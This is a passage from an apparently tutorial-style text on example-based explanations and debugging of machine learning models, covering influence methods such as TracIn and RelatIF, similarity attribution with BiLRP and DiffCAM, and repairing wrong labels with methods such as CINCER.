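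The scores depend on which checkpoints are used. Suppose training in the three-point example starts at θ = 0 and the designer saves checkpoints at θ = 0 and θ = 2. At the first, the product of gradients for (2, 5) is (−10)(−1) = 10, because a small rise from 0 brings the prediction closer to the correct answer. At the second, it is (−2)(1) = −2. With equal step sizes the sum is 8, compared with 2 for each (1, 1), so the example that caused the error ranks as the strongest proponent. This ranking is reasonable for training as a whole, but it does not explain why the model overshot. Garima and colleagues advise against using checkpoints from the very beginning, though their reason is that the loss fluctuates there.

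The TracIn paper compared the methods by giving 10 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label and ranking all the images by self-influence, the effect of an example on its own loss. A mislabelled image should rank high, because the network learns its wrong label mostly from that image. The first fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80 percent of the mislabelled images, compared with less than 50 percent for influence functions and representer points. This is good evidence that TracIn finds wrong labels, but the experiment did not test whether TracIn picks the right witness for a particular test input.

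In *Responsibility*, Khadivpour, Banerjee and Guzdial (2022) also record the training process, but for individual weights. After each step, they add the size of each weight's change to that weight's running total for every example used in the step. When the network makes a prediction, they find the most strongly activated weight and show the training example that changed it the most. The witness is specific to one training run, so another run on the same data may give a different one. Khadivpour and colleagues consider this a strength because they want to explain the particular network that the run produced.

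The method makes some crude assumptions. When a training step uses a batch, every example in it gets the same credit, so Khadivpour and colleagues mostly trained on one example at a time. The totals ignore the direction of each change, so they cannot separate supporting from opposing witnesses. The most active weight also may not be the one that decided the output.

Khadivpour and colleagues tested the method by training a second network to predict whether an image classifier was right. The second network was correct 64.1 percent of the time when it was also given the responsible example, 61.2 percent with the example chosen by influence functions, 58.2 percent with the nearest neighbour in raw pixels, and 58.6 percent with no example. But in a study with 300 people who tried to guess a classifier's output, the nearest neighbour did about as well as the responsible example. An example can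 help someone predict a model's behaviour even if it didn't cause that behaviour.

### Why outliers dominate the rankings

Influence scores often rank the same few training examples highest for very different test inputs. The score is proportional to the gradient of the loss on the training example, which is large when the model fits the example badly. In logistic regression, one factor of this gradient is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. That factor is 0.01 for an example whose label gets a probability of 99 percent, and 0.9 for one whose label gets 10 percent. Mislabelled and unusual examples therefore tend to rank high whatever the test input is.

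In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) measured how much the lists of most helpful training examples overlap between test images, using a small image network trained on CIFAR-10. They took the top five examples for each of 10,000 test images. These 50,000 selections included only 4,869 different examples, and the network gave the correct label of these examples an average probability of just 51 percent. Garima and colleagues had the same problem with TracIn and removed misclassified training examples from their lists to see a clearer pattern.

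Relative influence, or RelatIF, divides each score by the example's overall effect on the model. Barshan and colleagues derive it by asking which example could change the test loss the most if reweighting it may move the parameters only a fixed distance. An outlier moves the parameters a long way for a small change in its weight, so it uses up its allowance quickly. The resulting measure is

relative influence = influence of z on the test input / ‖H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)‖

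A second version instead limits the change in the model's outputs, and divides the example's influence by the square root of its self-influence. Both versions replace an inner product with a cosine, as when comparing embeddings, so an example's score depends only on the direction of its effect.

With relative influence, about 26,400 different examples filled the 50,000 places, and their labels had an average probability of more than 90 percent. Barshan and colleagues also removed the top example for each of 100 test digits and retrained a logistic regression. Test loss rose by an average of 0.0106 with ordinary influence, about 0.0085 with relative influence and 0.0048 with the nearest neighbour. The parameters moved about ten times as far with ordinary influence as with relative influence. Relative influence thus kept most of the effect on the test input while avoiding examples that change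 the whole model.

A network that classifies surnames by language correctly labeled "Vasyukov" as Russian. For this prediction, ordinary influence returned Russian names that the network misclassifies as Japanese, such as "Tokovoi" and "Bakai". Relative influence returned Russian names ending in "kov", such as "Gasyukov" and "Tzarakov". The relative influence list is a much better explanation for a user because it suggests that the network relies on the ending. The ordinary influence list shows a designer which training names the network has failed to learn.

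Relative influence can also discard evidence a designer needs. The three-point example has only one parameter, so every training example's effect is either positive or negative, and dividing it by its size leaves −1 for (2, 5) and +1 for each (1, 1). The point (2, 5), which caused the fault, no longer stands out, because it differed from the others mainly in the size of its effect. Barshan and colleagues accept that a data scientist with faulty data may want to see both lists.

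### From a ranking to a handful of examples

Simply showing the top ten examples from one of these rankings may give a list of outliers, or ten near-copies of the same example. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, published in January 2026, examines this selection step separately from the ranking. It introduces a score for how well the selected examples, taken together, can reproduce the gradient of the test input:

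selection relevance = 10 log₁₀ (average of ‖g‖² / average of ‖g − ĝ‖²)

Here g is the gradient for the test input, and ĝ is the closest match the method finds among weighted averages of the selected examples' gradients, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. The score is in decibels. A perfect match would have an infinite score, and a score of 0 means that ĝ matches g no better than a gradient of zero would.

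The researchers fine-tuned three language models with between 0.5 and 1 billion parameters to follow instructions. For each of 1,000 test inputs, they ranked 86,600 training examples in three ways. Two of the rankings used gradients, and the third, BM25, used only the words the texts shared. The ten most influential examples scored about −22 decibels under both gradient methods, far below the −2.6 of ten random examples. The ten least influential examples scored −0.1, and the ten with the most shared words scored +22.

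The measure penalises large gradients, which highly influential examples tend to have, so its scores are not a reason for designers to show the least influential examples. Suppose that the test gradient is (1, 0) and the only selected example has the gradient (10, 0). The two point in the same direction, but a single example's weight must equal one, so the error is 9 and the score is −19 decibels. An example with a gradient of zero would score 0. A score close to 0 may therefore mean only that the selected examples have almost no gradient.

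A fine-tuning test supports a more modest conclusion. The researchers trained each model for one step on the selected examples and compared the likelihood of its original output with the likelihood after a step on random examples. The gain over random examples had a correlation of only 0.09 with the relevance score across all selections, but 0.58 among selections scoring above 0 decibels. Selections scoring below 0 were on average about as effective as random examples.

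To avoid near-copies, the paper proposes choosing from the 100 top-ranked examples one at a time. Each choice weighs an example's influence against how much it improves coverage, defined as

coverage = Σᵢ (similarity of candidate i to the most similar selected example)

The sum runs over all the candidates, and a second copy of an example adds almost nothing to it because the first already covers the same ones. In one case, the plain top five included several nearly identical prompts, while an equal balance of influence and coverage kept only one of them. On average, this balance raised the score of the most influential examples only from about −22 to −20 decibels, but that of the word-overlap selection from 22 to 30.

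Coverage therefore helps most when the candidates are already relevant. However, the word-overlap ranking does not use the model, and the paper acknowledges that the examples the ranking found may have had little or no influence during training.

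## Showing what the test input and the witness share and where they differ

Even a well-chosen witness can fail to show a designer why it matters. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, planted words in film reviews so that the words predicted the label in the training data but not in the test data. Nine graduate students then looked at reviews that the trained model had misclassified and tried to name the planted words. They were right 3.7 percent of the time when they saw only the most influential training reviews, 31.6 percent with the important words of the test review highlighted, and 47.0 percent with the important words of the influential training reviews highlighted. Nine people are too few to tell with confidence which highlighting helped more, but the training reviews without highlighting clearly helped very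 little.

### Dividing a similarity score between pairs of features

If the designer chose the witness by similarity, the number to explain is the similarity score. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) divides this score among pairs of features, one from each input. The method is called BiLRP, after layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older way of making heat maps for classifiers.

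Suppose the two red, round objects from the earlier example each score 1 on redness and 1 on roundness, and the embedding is a single number, 0.1 × redness + 2 × roundness. Each embedding is then 2.1, and their dot product is 4.41. Expanding the product gives 4 from the two roundness terms, 0.01 from the two redness terms and 0.2 from each of the two mixed pairs. The model's similarity score for these objects therefore comes mostly from their shape.

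A deep network is not a simple sum, so BiLRP works backwards through the layers. It takes one entry of the embedding at a time and divides its value among the units in the layer below. Unit j in the lower layer receives this fraction of the value held by unit k above it:

aⱼ ρ(wⱼₖ) / Σⱼ aⱼ ρ(wⱼₖ), with ρ(w) = w + γ max(w, 0)

Here aⱼ is the activation of unit j and wⱼₖ is the weight that connects it to unit k. The constant γ gives extra credit to positive contributions, which makes the result less noisy. At the bottom, each input feature i has a share Rᵢₘ of embedding entry m. BiLRP does this for both inputs, x and x′, and combines the shares:

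R(i, i′) = Σₘ Rᵢₘ(x) Rᵢ′ₘ(x′)

A pair of features gets a high score if both contribute to the same entries of the embedding. In a network without constant terms, whose units output zero for any negative input, the scores of all the pairs add up exactly to the similarity.

Eberle and colleagues tested BiLRP on a small network they had trained to count the matching digits in two six-digit sequences, a task where they knew which pairs of digits should get credit for the count. BiLRP came closer to the true matches than the three simpler methods they tried.

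They then applied it to VGG-16, a standard image classifier, and found several similarities with unexpected causes. Two photographs, each of a large animal, were similar because of a small white calf at the side of one of them. Two video frames of a footballer taking a corner kick were similar partly because of the corner flag, which did not move. Two frames of a golfer matched because of a small red object in the grass. Part of the score for scanned astronomical tables came from their borders. The scores all looked reasonable, so a designer would have had no reason to question them.

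*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) reports a more serious case in PubMedCLIP, a model that produces embeddings of medical images. Pairs of chest X-rays from COVID patients had similar embeddings because both had text annotations. A nearest-neighbour search would therefore have returned a witness with the right diagnosis for a bad reason. A classifier trained on these embeddings had a balanced accuracy of 88.6 percent overall, but in the more varied of its two data sources it wrongly diagnosed COVID in 40 percent of the patients who didn't have it.

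The same researchers checked some of their findings by changing the data. CLIP, a general-purpose image model, matched photographs of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner. When the researchers put the logo on every picture, CLIP's accuracy on eight classes of truck fell from 85.0 to 80.5 percent. Two other models matched photographs of fish by the people in them. On a balanced set of fish photographs that all contained people, one model's accuracy fell from 82.2 to 78.6 percent and the other's from 83.1 to 75.6 percent. These drops are better evidence than the highlighted pairs alone, because a designer can always pick out a few striking pairs.

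*Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) reports that BiLRP also works for text. BiLRP's main limitation for a designer is that it uses neither the witness's label nor the training process, so it explains only the resemblance between the test input and the witness.

### Marking the part of the witness that carried the influence

Training-feature attribution starts from an influence score instead. The score depends on the content of the training example, so one can ask how it would change if part of that content changed. For feature k of a training input x, the importance is

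∂I(z, z_test) / ∂xₖ

where I is the influence of the training example z on the test input. The result is a heat map drawn on the witness.

Comparing a test input with a witness is most useful when the cause of an error is missing from the test input. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained a network to tell sheep from cows, and put a red square in the corner of training pictures of sheep. The network learned to identify sheep by the square and often classified sheep without one as cows. Grad-CAM, a widely used heat-map method, mostly highlighted the sheep in a misclassified test picture, which had no square to highlight. The most influential training pictures showed sheep with the square, and the heat map on the witness highlighted the square.

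Pezeshkpour and colleagues found a similar advantage in text. Their model judged whether one sentence follows from another, and it tended to answer yes if the two shared many words. Highlighting words in the test pairs could not reveal this tendency, because every word of the second sentence also appeared in the first. The training pairs also contained words that were not shared. When the researchers chose witnesses by the distance between embeddings, the top-ranked word in the witness was a shared one in 72 to 81 percent of cases, depending on how they computed the heat map. With relative influence, it was a shared one in 38 to 40 percent of cases, compared with 17 percent for a random word. Similar witnesses therefore worked better for this purpose, even though the method was designed to explain influence.

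A highlighted word may not be the cause of a fault, so Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested possible causes by editing the input. In a model that detects offensive tweets, hiding exclamation marks changed 7.6 percent of the predictions for tweets that contained them, compared with 1.8 percent when a random word was hidden. In a model that answers yes-or-no questions, the witnesses often shared the form of the test question, such as "Is X the same as Y?" Changing this to "Is X different from Y?" should reverse every answer, but it reversed only 23 percent of them.

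For images, Bacha and George use the cosine between the gradients of the loss on the training picture and on the test picture, because ordinary influence functions kept returning outliers. The heat map depends on the test input as well as the witness. For a training picture containing a person and a dog, it highlights the person if the test picture is labelled "person" and the dog if it is labelled "dog". In one example, the network misclassified a sheep as a dog, and the most harmful training pictures were a dalmatian that looked rather like the sheep and a picture of a dog and a sheep together, in which the heat map highlighted the dog. The second picture presents the same kind of problem as the small antelope beside the elephant.

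Such a map measures the response to tiny changes in the pixels, so it has the same weakness as other gradient heat maps. Bacha and George therefore tested what the highlighted pixels could teach a network. For 1,000 pairs of pictures, they kept the top 20 percent of the first picture's pixels, replaced the rest with the average value, and trained for one step on the result. The loss on the second picture fell by 0.08 on average, whereas it rose by 0.08 when they kept a random 20 percent of the pixels. This is good evidence that the map finds pixels that matter for learning. But the pictures came from a set held back from training, so the test doesn't show what the network had learned from its training pictures.

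### Mapping differences from a group of examples

A designer may also want to know what sets the test input apart. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DiffCAM*, make a heat map of the differences between a test picture and a group of reference pictures. The last layers of an image network consist of channels, each of which records where in the picture a certain pattern appears. DiffCAM gives each channel a weight and adds up the weighted channels at every location. The weights are

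w = S⁻¹ (z − μ)

where z is the test picture's embedding, μ is the average embedding of the reference group, and S measures how much the reference pictures vary among themselves. This choice of w separates the test picture from the group as far as possible relative to the group's own spread.

Suppose the test picture differs from the average by 2 in one channel and by 3 in another, and the corresponding entries of S are 1 and 9, with zeros elsewhere. The weights are 2/1 = 2 and 3/9 = 0.33. The second difference is larger, but it gets less weight because the reference pictures often differ that much from each other.

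What a comparison shows depends on the group the test input is compared with. For example, comparing a 9 with all the 0s shows why it is not a 0, while comparing a 0 with other 0s shows what is odd about it. Li and colleagues used other 0s to examine handwritten 0s that a network had misclassified, mostly as 6s. The heat maps highlighted breaks in the loop and stray curves or dots. A designer could respond by collecting more 0s with these features.

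The formula also works with a single witness. S is then zero, but DiffCAM adds a small constant to its diagonal so that it can be inverted. The weights become proportional to the difference between the two embeddings, so they no longer reflect which differences are ordinary. The map covers only the test picture, so a feature that only the witness has will hardly show up. To find such a feature, the designer can swap the two pictures and make a second map.

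DiffCAM computes the weights without using the model's output, so it suits models that produce only embeddings, but it may also highlight a difference that the classifier ignores. On ordinary photographs, blurring out the highlighted pixels lowered the predicted probability about as much as with other heat-map methods, which suggests that, on average, the classifier does use those pixels. Li and colleagues did not test whether mending the broken loops in the misread 0s would make the network read them correctly.

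### Showing examples for and against

Adding more examples can also show what a pair has in common. *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) sorts influential training examples by whether they support or oppose the prediction and whether their label matches the predicted class. It then chooses which kinds to show based on what the user already thinks of the prediction.

| Kind of example | Effect on the prediction | Label | Shown if the prediction is |
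|---|---|---|---|
| Support | For | Predicted class | Correct, wrong or ambiguous |
| Support by contrast | For | Other class | Correct or wrong |
| Oppose | Against | Other class | Wrong or ambiguous |
| Oppose by contrast | Against | Predicted class | Wrong |

A training example can support a prediction of the opposite class. When a spam filter trains on a harmless message, it also learns what spam does not look like, and this can raise the spam score of a message with quite different features.

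For a correct prediction, the user sees why the model chose this class and what the alternative looks like. For an ambiguous one, the user sees the best evidence for each class. A designer investigating an error sees all four kinds of examples, because the pattern across them can reveal a misleading feature. If the model relies on such a feature, the feature should appear in the supporting and opposing examples but not in those that support by contrast.

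In an example from Nematov and colleagues, a network classified a photograph of a fish as a dog. The supporting examples were dogs with people, and the opposing examples also contained people. People were not a common feature of the examples that supported the classification by contrast. This suggests that the network used people as a sign of a dog. As confirmation, the researchers found other misclassified fish photographs that contained people, but this is weak confirmation unless we know how many photographs of fish with people the network classified correctly.

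Within each kind, AIDE keeps only examples with extreme influence scores. It then picks a few of them one at a time, balancing influence, similarity to the test input and variety. The similarity requirement removes outliers unrelated to the test input but keeps those that resemble it, whereas relative influence ranks all outliers lower.

This difference matters when outliers help explain the prediction. Nematov and colleagues planted a rule in a spam filter's training data by relabelling short text messages that contained a question mark, labelling most of them spam and the rest harmless. For test messages of this type, 88 percent of AIDE's supporting examples followed the rule and 80 percent of its opposing examples broke it. The figures were 52 and 74 percent for ordinary influence functions, and 22 and 10 percent for relative influence.

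The researchers tested AIDE only on tasks with two classes. With more than two, "other class" could mean all the remaining classes together or each one separately, and the second option would give the designer many more examples to look through. Most of the 33 people they surveyed found the explanations helpful, but none saw a rival method's explanations for comparison.

### Adjusting a known case until it matches the test input

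When the inputs are tables of attributes, a designer can see every difference at once but may not know how much each one matters. *Comparables XAI* borrows a method from property appraisers, who estimate a house's price by adjusting the known prices of similar houses, called comparables.

Suppose a comparable sold for $500,000. The house to be valued has 1,500 more square feet of living area, but its build quality is two grades lower. If 1,000 square feet are worth $70,000 and a grade is worth $30,000, the adjustment is

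1.5 × $70,000 − 2 × $30,000 = $105,000 − $60,000 = +$45,000

and the estimate is $545,000. The weakness of this method is that it uses fixed rates. An extra 1,000 square feet may add much less to a large house than to a small one, so the rates become unreliable when the houses are very different.

*Comparables XAI* replaces the fixed rates with a path along the model's own predictions. The path, called a trace, starts at the comparable's attributes and ends at those of the test input. It passes through a few hypothetical cases in between. On each segment the value changes at constant rates, but the rates may differ from one segment to the next. An optimiser adjusts the hypothetical cases and the rates together to minimise a weighted sum of five penalties:

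- Faithfulness: the gap between the value on the trace and the model's prediction for the same attributes.
- Sparsity: the total size of the attribute changes along the trace, which is meant to keep each step simple.
- Disjointness: the largest number of times that any one attribute changes.
- Monotonicity: a penalty whenever an attribute or the value reverses direction.
- Evenness: the variance of the changes in value from step to step.

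The researchers gave sparsity and disjointness a weight of 10 and the others a weight of 1. Despite its name, the sparsity penalty only discourages attributes from reversing direction. If none reverses, the total change is the same whether the attributes change one at a time or all together. Disjointness keeps the trace from returning to the same attribute.

One trace in the paper starts from a house that sold for $600,000. Reducing the living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet lowers the price by $76,800. Improving the condition from 3 to 4 adds $2,800, and reducing the distance from downtown from 2.39 to 2.34 miles adds $44,800. The adjusted price is about $570,800. A second comparable gives $662,300, and an average of the two weighted by similarity (46 and 54 percent) gives a final estimate of $620,200.

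The last step of that trace should interest a designer because moving a house about 80 metres closer to downtown adds 16 times as much as improving its condition. A fixed rate per mile would have hidden this jump, which might reflect a real boundary between neighbourhoods or a quirk of the training data that the model fitted.

A designer can also check the trace against the model. If the trace matched the model exactly, the three adjustments would add up to the difference between the model's predictions for the two houses. The model predicts $554,400 for the comparable and $504,600 for the test house, a difference of −$49,800. The adjustments add up to −$29,200, so the trace leaves $20,600 of the difference unexplained.

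The amount assigned to each attribute can also depend on the order of the steps. Suppose a model's price is $50,000 × area × grade, with area in thousands of square feet. Increasing the area from 1 to 2 and the grade from 6 to 8 raises the price from $300,000 to $800,000. If the area changes first, it accounts for $300,000 of the increase and the grade for $200,000. If the grade changes first, it accounts for $100,000 and the area for $400,000. Both traces are faithful, so a designer should be cautious about drawing conclusions from the size of a single step.

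The researchers compared traces with three simpler explanations: unadjusted comparables, a linear regression fitted to the comparables, and adjustments at fixed rates estimated near each comparable. They used data on house prices, salaries, energy use, drug sensitivity and crop yields. Traces came closest to both the model's predictions and the true values. They also gave the most consistent estimates across different comparables.

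In the main user study, 330 people estimated house prices or salaries, giving each estimate as a range they were 90 percent sure contained the true value. Each person saw one type of explanation, with one to four comparables. People who saw traces made smaller errors and gave narrower ranges than people who saw other explanations. Fixed-rate adjustments were no better than unadjusted comparables, so the benefit of traces came from following the model's curve rather than from simply adjusting the comparables. Two or three comparables worked best, and errors rose again with four. People did not rate traces as easier to use than the other explanations, and some of the 25 students in an earlier study found the expanded table overwhelming.

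These results show that traces help people estimate a true value, but nobody in the studies tried to find a fault in the model. The traces begin with the comparable's actual price, so they correct for the model's error on that house. To help people find faults, a trace should explain the model's output, so it should begin with the model's prediction for the comparable instead.

The researchers also interviewed five property professionals, who liked seeing one attribute change at a time. One objected that the hypothetical houses in between have no market price, so each further adjustment rests on a guess. A hypothetical house may also be unlike anything in the training data, in which case the model's prediction for it means little. The designer should look for real training examples close to that house before treating a surprising step as a fault.

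## Turning a pair into a repair

After comparing a test input with its witness, a designer has to decide what to change. Similar errors may call for a new label, more data, a better embedding, or no change to the model.

| What the pair shows | What to do | What to check before keeping the change |
|---|---|---|
| The witness has the wrong label | Correct the label | How the example got its label, and whether the error disappears after retraining |
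| The two share only an irrelevant feature | Add examples that break its link with the label, or remove the feature | Whether changing the feature still changes the output |
| Even the nearest witness is far away | Collect data of the missing kind | Accuracy on more cases of that kind, kept out of training |
| The two look alike to the model but not to an expert | Improve the embedding | Whether the model now separates other pairs that experts tell apart |
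| The test input has the wrong label | Correct it and leave the model alone | Whether people who have not seen the model's output agree on the new label |

The designer should check the test label first, because if it is wrong, any other repair would teach the model the wrong answer. Wrong labels are common. Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd (2026), in *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*, cite an audit by Northcutt and colleagues that found them in at least 6 percent of the validation images in ImageNet, a standard image collection. If a classifier disagrees with 10 percent of those labels, more than half of its apparent errors could be labeling errors.

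A poor embedding is harder to notice because the output may still be right. Koh and Liang trained two models to tell dogs from fish, using 900 training images of each. The first compared raw pixels, and the second used the embeddings of a large image network. Both correctly classified a photograph of a clownfish. But the most helpful training images for the first model resembled the photograph only superficially, while those for the second model shared the distinctive look of a clownfish. An expert who saw both sets of witnesses would trust only the second model with new photographs. The designer needs to check a repaired embedding on pairs not used in the repair, since an embedding can easily be adjusted to separate one particular pair.

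### Correcting wrong labels

Koh and Liang tested label correction on a spam filter. They flipped the labels of a random 10 percent of 4,147 training emails and trained a logistic regression on all of them. They simulated a person who checks the emails in order of self-influence and corrects each flipped label. Over 40 repeats with different flips, the simulated person needed fewer checks to repair the data this way than by starting with the highest training loss or checking at random. The simulated person never made a mistake, and random flips are easier to recognise than the errors people make when two classes look alike.

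Self-influence works less well once a network has memorised its wrong labels. As the probability the network gives to a wrong label approaches 1, the gradient of the loss on that example shrinks, and self-influence shrinks with it. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) removes the effect of the gradient's size by taking the absolute value of each entry and dividing it by the sum of these values. The gradients (0.3, −0.1) and (0.003, −0.001) both become (0.75, 0.25). The method compares this pattern with the average pattern of each class, tries the closest other class as the label, and flags the example if the new label fits better.

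The method was tested on photographs labeled by human annotators, who got about 40 percent of the labels wrong. By then, the networks had learned at least 99 percent of the wrong labels. The new method had an AUC (the chance that a random wrong label gets a more suspicious score than a random right one) of 0.94 to 0.96, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for self-influence, the loss and the size of the gradient. Retraining without the flagged examples raised test accuracy by an average of 11.5 percentage points across 22 combinations of data and network. Removing the same number of random examples did not help.

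A person should still choose the new label. In the median setting, the method proposed the true class for 73 percent of the wrong labels, so automatic relabelling would replace many errors with new ones. The method also often misses the errors that are easiest to make, those that name a related class. In a dataset with 100 classes, it found only 28 percent of these, compared with 54 percent of the wrong labels that named an unrelated class. A mislabelled witness that closely resembles the test input will often have the label of a related class, so if the method doesn't flag a witness, that is weak evidence that its label is right.

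Cleaning labels does not always help. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues studied a model that predicts which of 870,514 apps Google will remove from its store for breaking the rules. The label "removed" shows only that an app disappeared, which also happens when a developer withdraws it. Three methods for detecting wrong labels agreed on 7,598 suspicious apps. The model never improved when the researchers dropped flagged apps from the data, whether they dropped those flagged by a particular method, by at least one of the three or by all three. Dropping more apps hurt performance more.

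Some of the flagged labels were probably wrong, since flagged apps appeared at only 0.43 times the expected rate among the removals that two malware scanners most firmly confirmed. But the test labels came from the same record of disappearances, so a model that became better at predicting rule-breaking and worse at predicting voluntary withdrawals would get a lower score. To find out whether a label repair worked, the designer needs test labels from a source that does not share the fault.

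### Asking about both labels

Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations*, turn the comparison into a question for an annotator. Their method, CINCER, handles labelled examples that arrive one at a time. An earlier approach, skeptical learning, has the annotator check a new example if its label seems wrong given the model's predictions, but never rechecks examples already in the training set. Any wrong label in that set therefore stays, and can make similar errors harder to detect later.

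CINCER first computes a margin for the new example:

margin = P(label the model predicts) − P(label the example came with)

Suppose a handwritten digit arrives with the label 1, but the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to the label 7 and only 0.1 to the label 1. The margin is the difference between the two, 0.7. If the margin is below a threshold (0.2 in the experiments), CINCER adds the example to the training data unchanged. Otherwise it treats the example as suspicious and looks for a training example, called the counter-example, to show beside it.

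Teso and colleagues want the counter-example to have three properties:

- **Contrastive:** removing it and retraining would raise the probability of the suspicious label, here 1, as much as possible. It therefore helps explain why the model doubts that label.
- **Influential:** if its own label is wrong, correcting it would improve the model as much as possible.
- **Pertinent:** the annotator can see why it is relevant. CINCER considers only training examples whose label matches the model's prediction, which here means examples labelled 7.

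The influence score covers both of the first two properties. The loss is −log P, so the gradient of the probability P is −P times the gradient of the loss. Since P is the same for every candidate, ranking the candidates by their effect on P gives the same order as ranking them by their effect on the loss. CINCER picks the candidate whose removal should lower the loss on the suspicious label the most. This measures the candidate's effect on one example, so it is only indirect evidence that correcting the candidate would improve the model overall.

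The annotator then sees both digits and can change one label, both or neither. If the counter-example really is a 7, the new digit is probably mislabelled. If the counter-example is a 1 labelled 7, it may have caused the model to flag a correctly labelled digit. CINCER stores both examples with the annotator's labels and retrains the model. If both labels were already right, the pair may indicate missing data or a poor embedding, but CINCER has no step for repairing either.

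### Why CINCER replaces the Hessian

The influence score requires the inverse of the Hessian, which describes how the loss curves around the trained parameters. If training stops before it reaches a minimum, the loss may curve downwards in some directions. In a model with one parameter, a curvature of −2 instead of 2 would reverse the sign of every score, so CINCER would pick the most helpful example instead of the most harmful one. Wrong labels distort the curvature further. Teso and colleagues found that the resulting rankings were unstable and that the usual remedies did not help enough.

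They replaced the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix:

F = average over training inputs xₖ of E[g gᵀ], with g = ∇ log P(y | xₖ)

Here E is the average over labels y drawn from the model's own predictions. For any direction v, the curvature vᵀFv is an average of the squares (g · v)², so it is never negative. The training labels do not appear in the formula, so wrong labels affect F only through the learned parameters. If the model matches the data well, F is close to the Hessian. With noisy labels the match is poorer, but F still captures much of the curvature.

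The full matrix is too large for most networks, so CINCER computes it only for the last layer. In a comparison of how often the top-ranked counter-examples were mislabelled, the full matrix did best and the last-layer version was a close second. Both generally did better than the standard approximation of the Hessian.

### How well CINCER works

Teso and colleagues used five datasets: income records, breast cancer cases, newsgroup posts, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They corrupted 20 percent of the training labels at random and started each model with 500 examples for the newsgroup posts and 100 for the other datasets. They compared CINCER with two baselines. One was skeptical learning, and the other found counter-examples in the same way as CINCER but deleted them whenever the annotator judged the new example correct.

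CINCER corrected between 33 and 80 percent more labels than these baselines, and its models did better on clean test data. It generally detected around 75 percent of the mislabelled examples, compared with 50 percent for the other methods. About 5 percent of its questions involved no wrong label. Its advantage over deletion suggests that a corrected example is still useful for training the model.

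The annotator answered a similar number of questions with each method, between 21 and 58 depending on the dataset. But each CINCER question covers two labels, while a skeptical learning question covers one, so part of the gain comes from having the annotator check more labels. Comparing CINCER with a version that uses the nearest neighbour as the counter-example is fairer, because that version's questions also cover two labels. CINCER's models still did better, even on the income records, where both versions corrected the same number of labels. Choosing the witness by influence therefore also contributed to the gain.

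This method suits random errors. If an annotator has mislabelled a whole group of similar examples, correcting one leaves the others wrong. Teso and colleagues suggest choosing groups of counter-examples in such cases.

### Breaking a misleading link

A witness may share little with the test input except a feature that should not matter. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a 2021 survey, notes that such examples can reveal artefacts, accidental patterns in the data that predict the label.

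In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) looked for artefacts in language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They trained a language model on 10,000 sentence pairs from MultiNLI, a general collection, and tested it on HANS. In every HANS pair, all the words of the second sentence also appear in the first, but the second follows from the first in only half the pairs.

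The model correctly predicted that "The secretary encouraged the manager" follows from "The manager was encouraged by the secretary." One of the strongest supporting witnesses paired "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price." This pair is on a different topic and doesn't use the passive voice, but it also repeats words in a different order. The strongest opposing witnesses also had many shared words. This suggests that the model may have reached the right answer by counting shared words rather than identifying who encouraged whom.

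To measure this pattern, Han and colleagues fitted a curve to the training pairs for each test pair:

share of overlapping words = a s² + b s + c

Here *s* is the influence score. A positive *a* means that overlap is high among both the strongest supporters and the strongest opponents. The average *a* was about 0.0033 for the HANS pairs and 0.00065 for 50 ordinary pairs. When the researchers added "not" to the second sentence of some HANS pairs, the average *a* fell from 0.0031 to 0.0005 and the corresponding value for negation rose from −0.0011 to 0.0003, so the model seems to use "not" as a competing clue.

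The value of a was almost the same whether the model judged that the second sentence followed or that it did not, so a designer cannot use it to determine whether overlap decided a particular output. It may also partly reflect resemblance, since a test pair with complete overlap has more in common with training pairs that overlap heavily. Han and colleagues regard the pattern as necessary but not sufficient evidence that the model used the artefact. They also checked that the influential examples mattered as a group by removing the most supportive 10 percent of the training pairs and retraining. This lowered the model's confidence in its outputs by 11.6 percent on average, while removing a random 10 percent hardly changed it.

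A designer cannot delete word overlap from the input, because it is a relation between the two sentences. One repair is to add training pairs whose words overlap completely but where the second sentence does not follow from the first. *Influence Tuning* (2021) instead changes the training objective. For a given example, it samples training examples with the same label and divides them by whether they share the irrelevant feature. It then penalises any difference between the two groups' average influence. This requires the designer to have already identified the feature and to know which examples have it.

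### Supplying the missing cases

The hospital experiment described earlier shows why a designer should not assume that an influential witness is a bad example. Koh and Liang left four children in the training data. The one who was not readmitted was strongly helpful for the misclassified child, and the three who were readmitted were strongly harmful. A calculation like training-feature attribution showed that much of this influence came from the feature marking a patient as a child.

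All four records were correct, so there was nothing to relabel. The three harmful ones had so much influence because there were few other children to outweigh them. Koh and Liang diagnosed the fault but did not repair it. They had created it themselves by deleting 20 records, so putting those records back would restore the original data. A designer who had not created the fault would have to collect records of more children, without choosing them by outcome, and check the new model on children from hospitals that were not in the training data.

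If collecting data is slow, the designer can train the model further on examples it already has. Guo, Rajani and colleagues (2020), in *FastIF*, did this with a MultiNLI model that performed poorly on HANS. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Pick ten correctly labelled HANS pairs, called anchors, from a set kept apart from the test data.
2. Find the MultiNLI training pairs that most help the model on the anchors.
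3. Take one gradient step on ten of these helpful pairs.
4. Repeat this ten times with new anchors.

For a wrong output, the helpful training pairs are opposing witnesses, so the repair gives more weight to examples that already counted against the error. For most kinds of error, Guo and colleagues found a few strongly helpful pairs and many weakly harmful ones, so deleting a few harmful pairs would achieve little.

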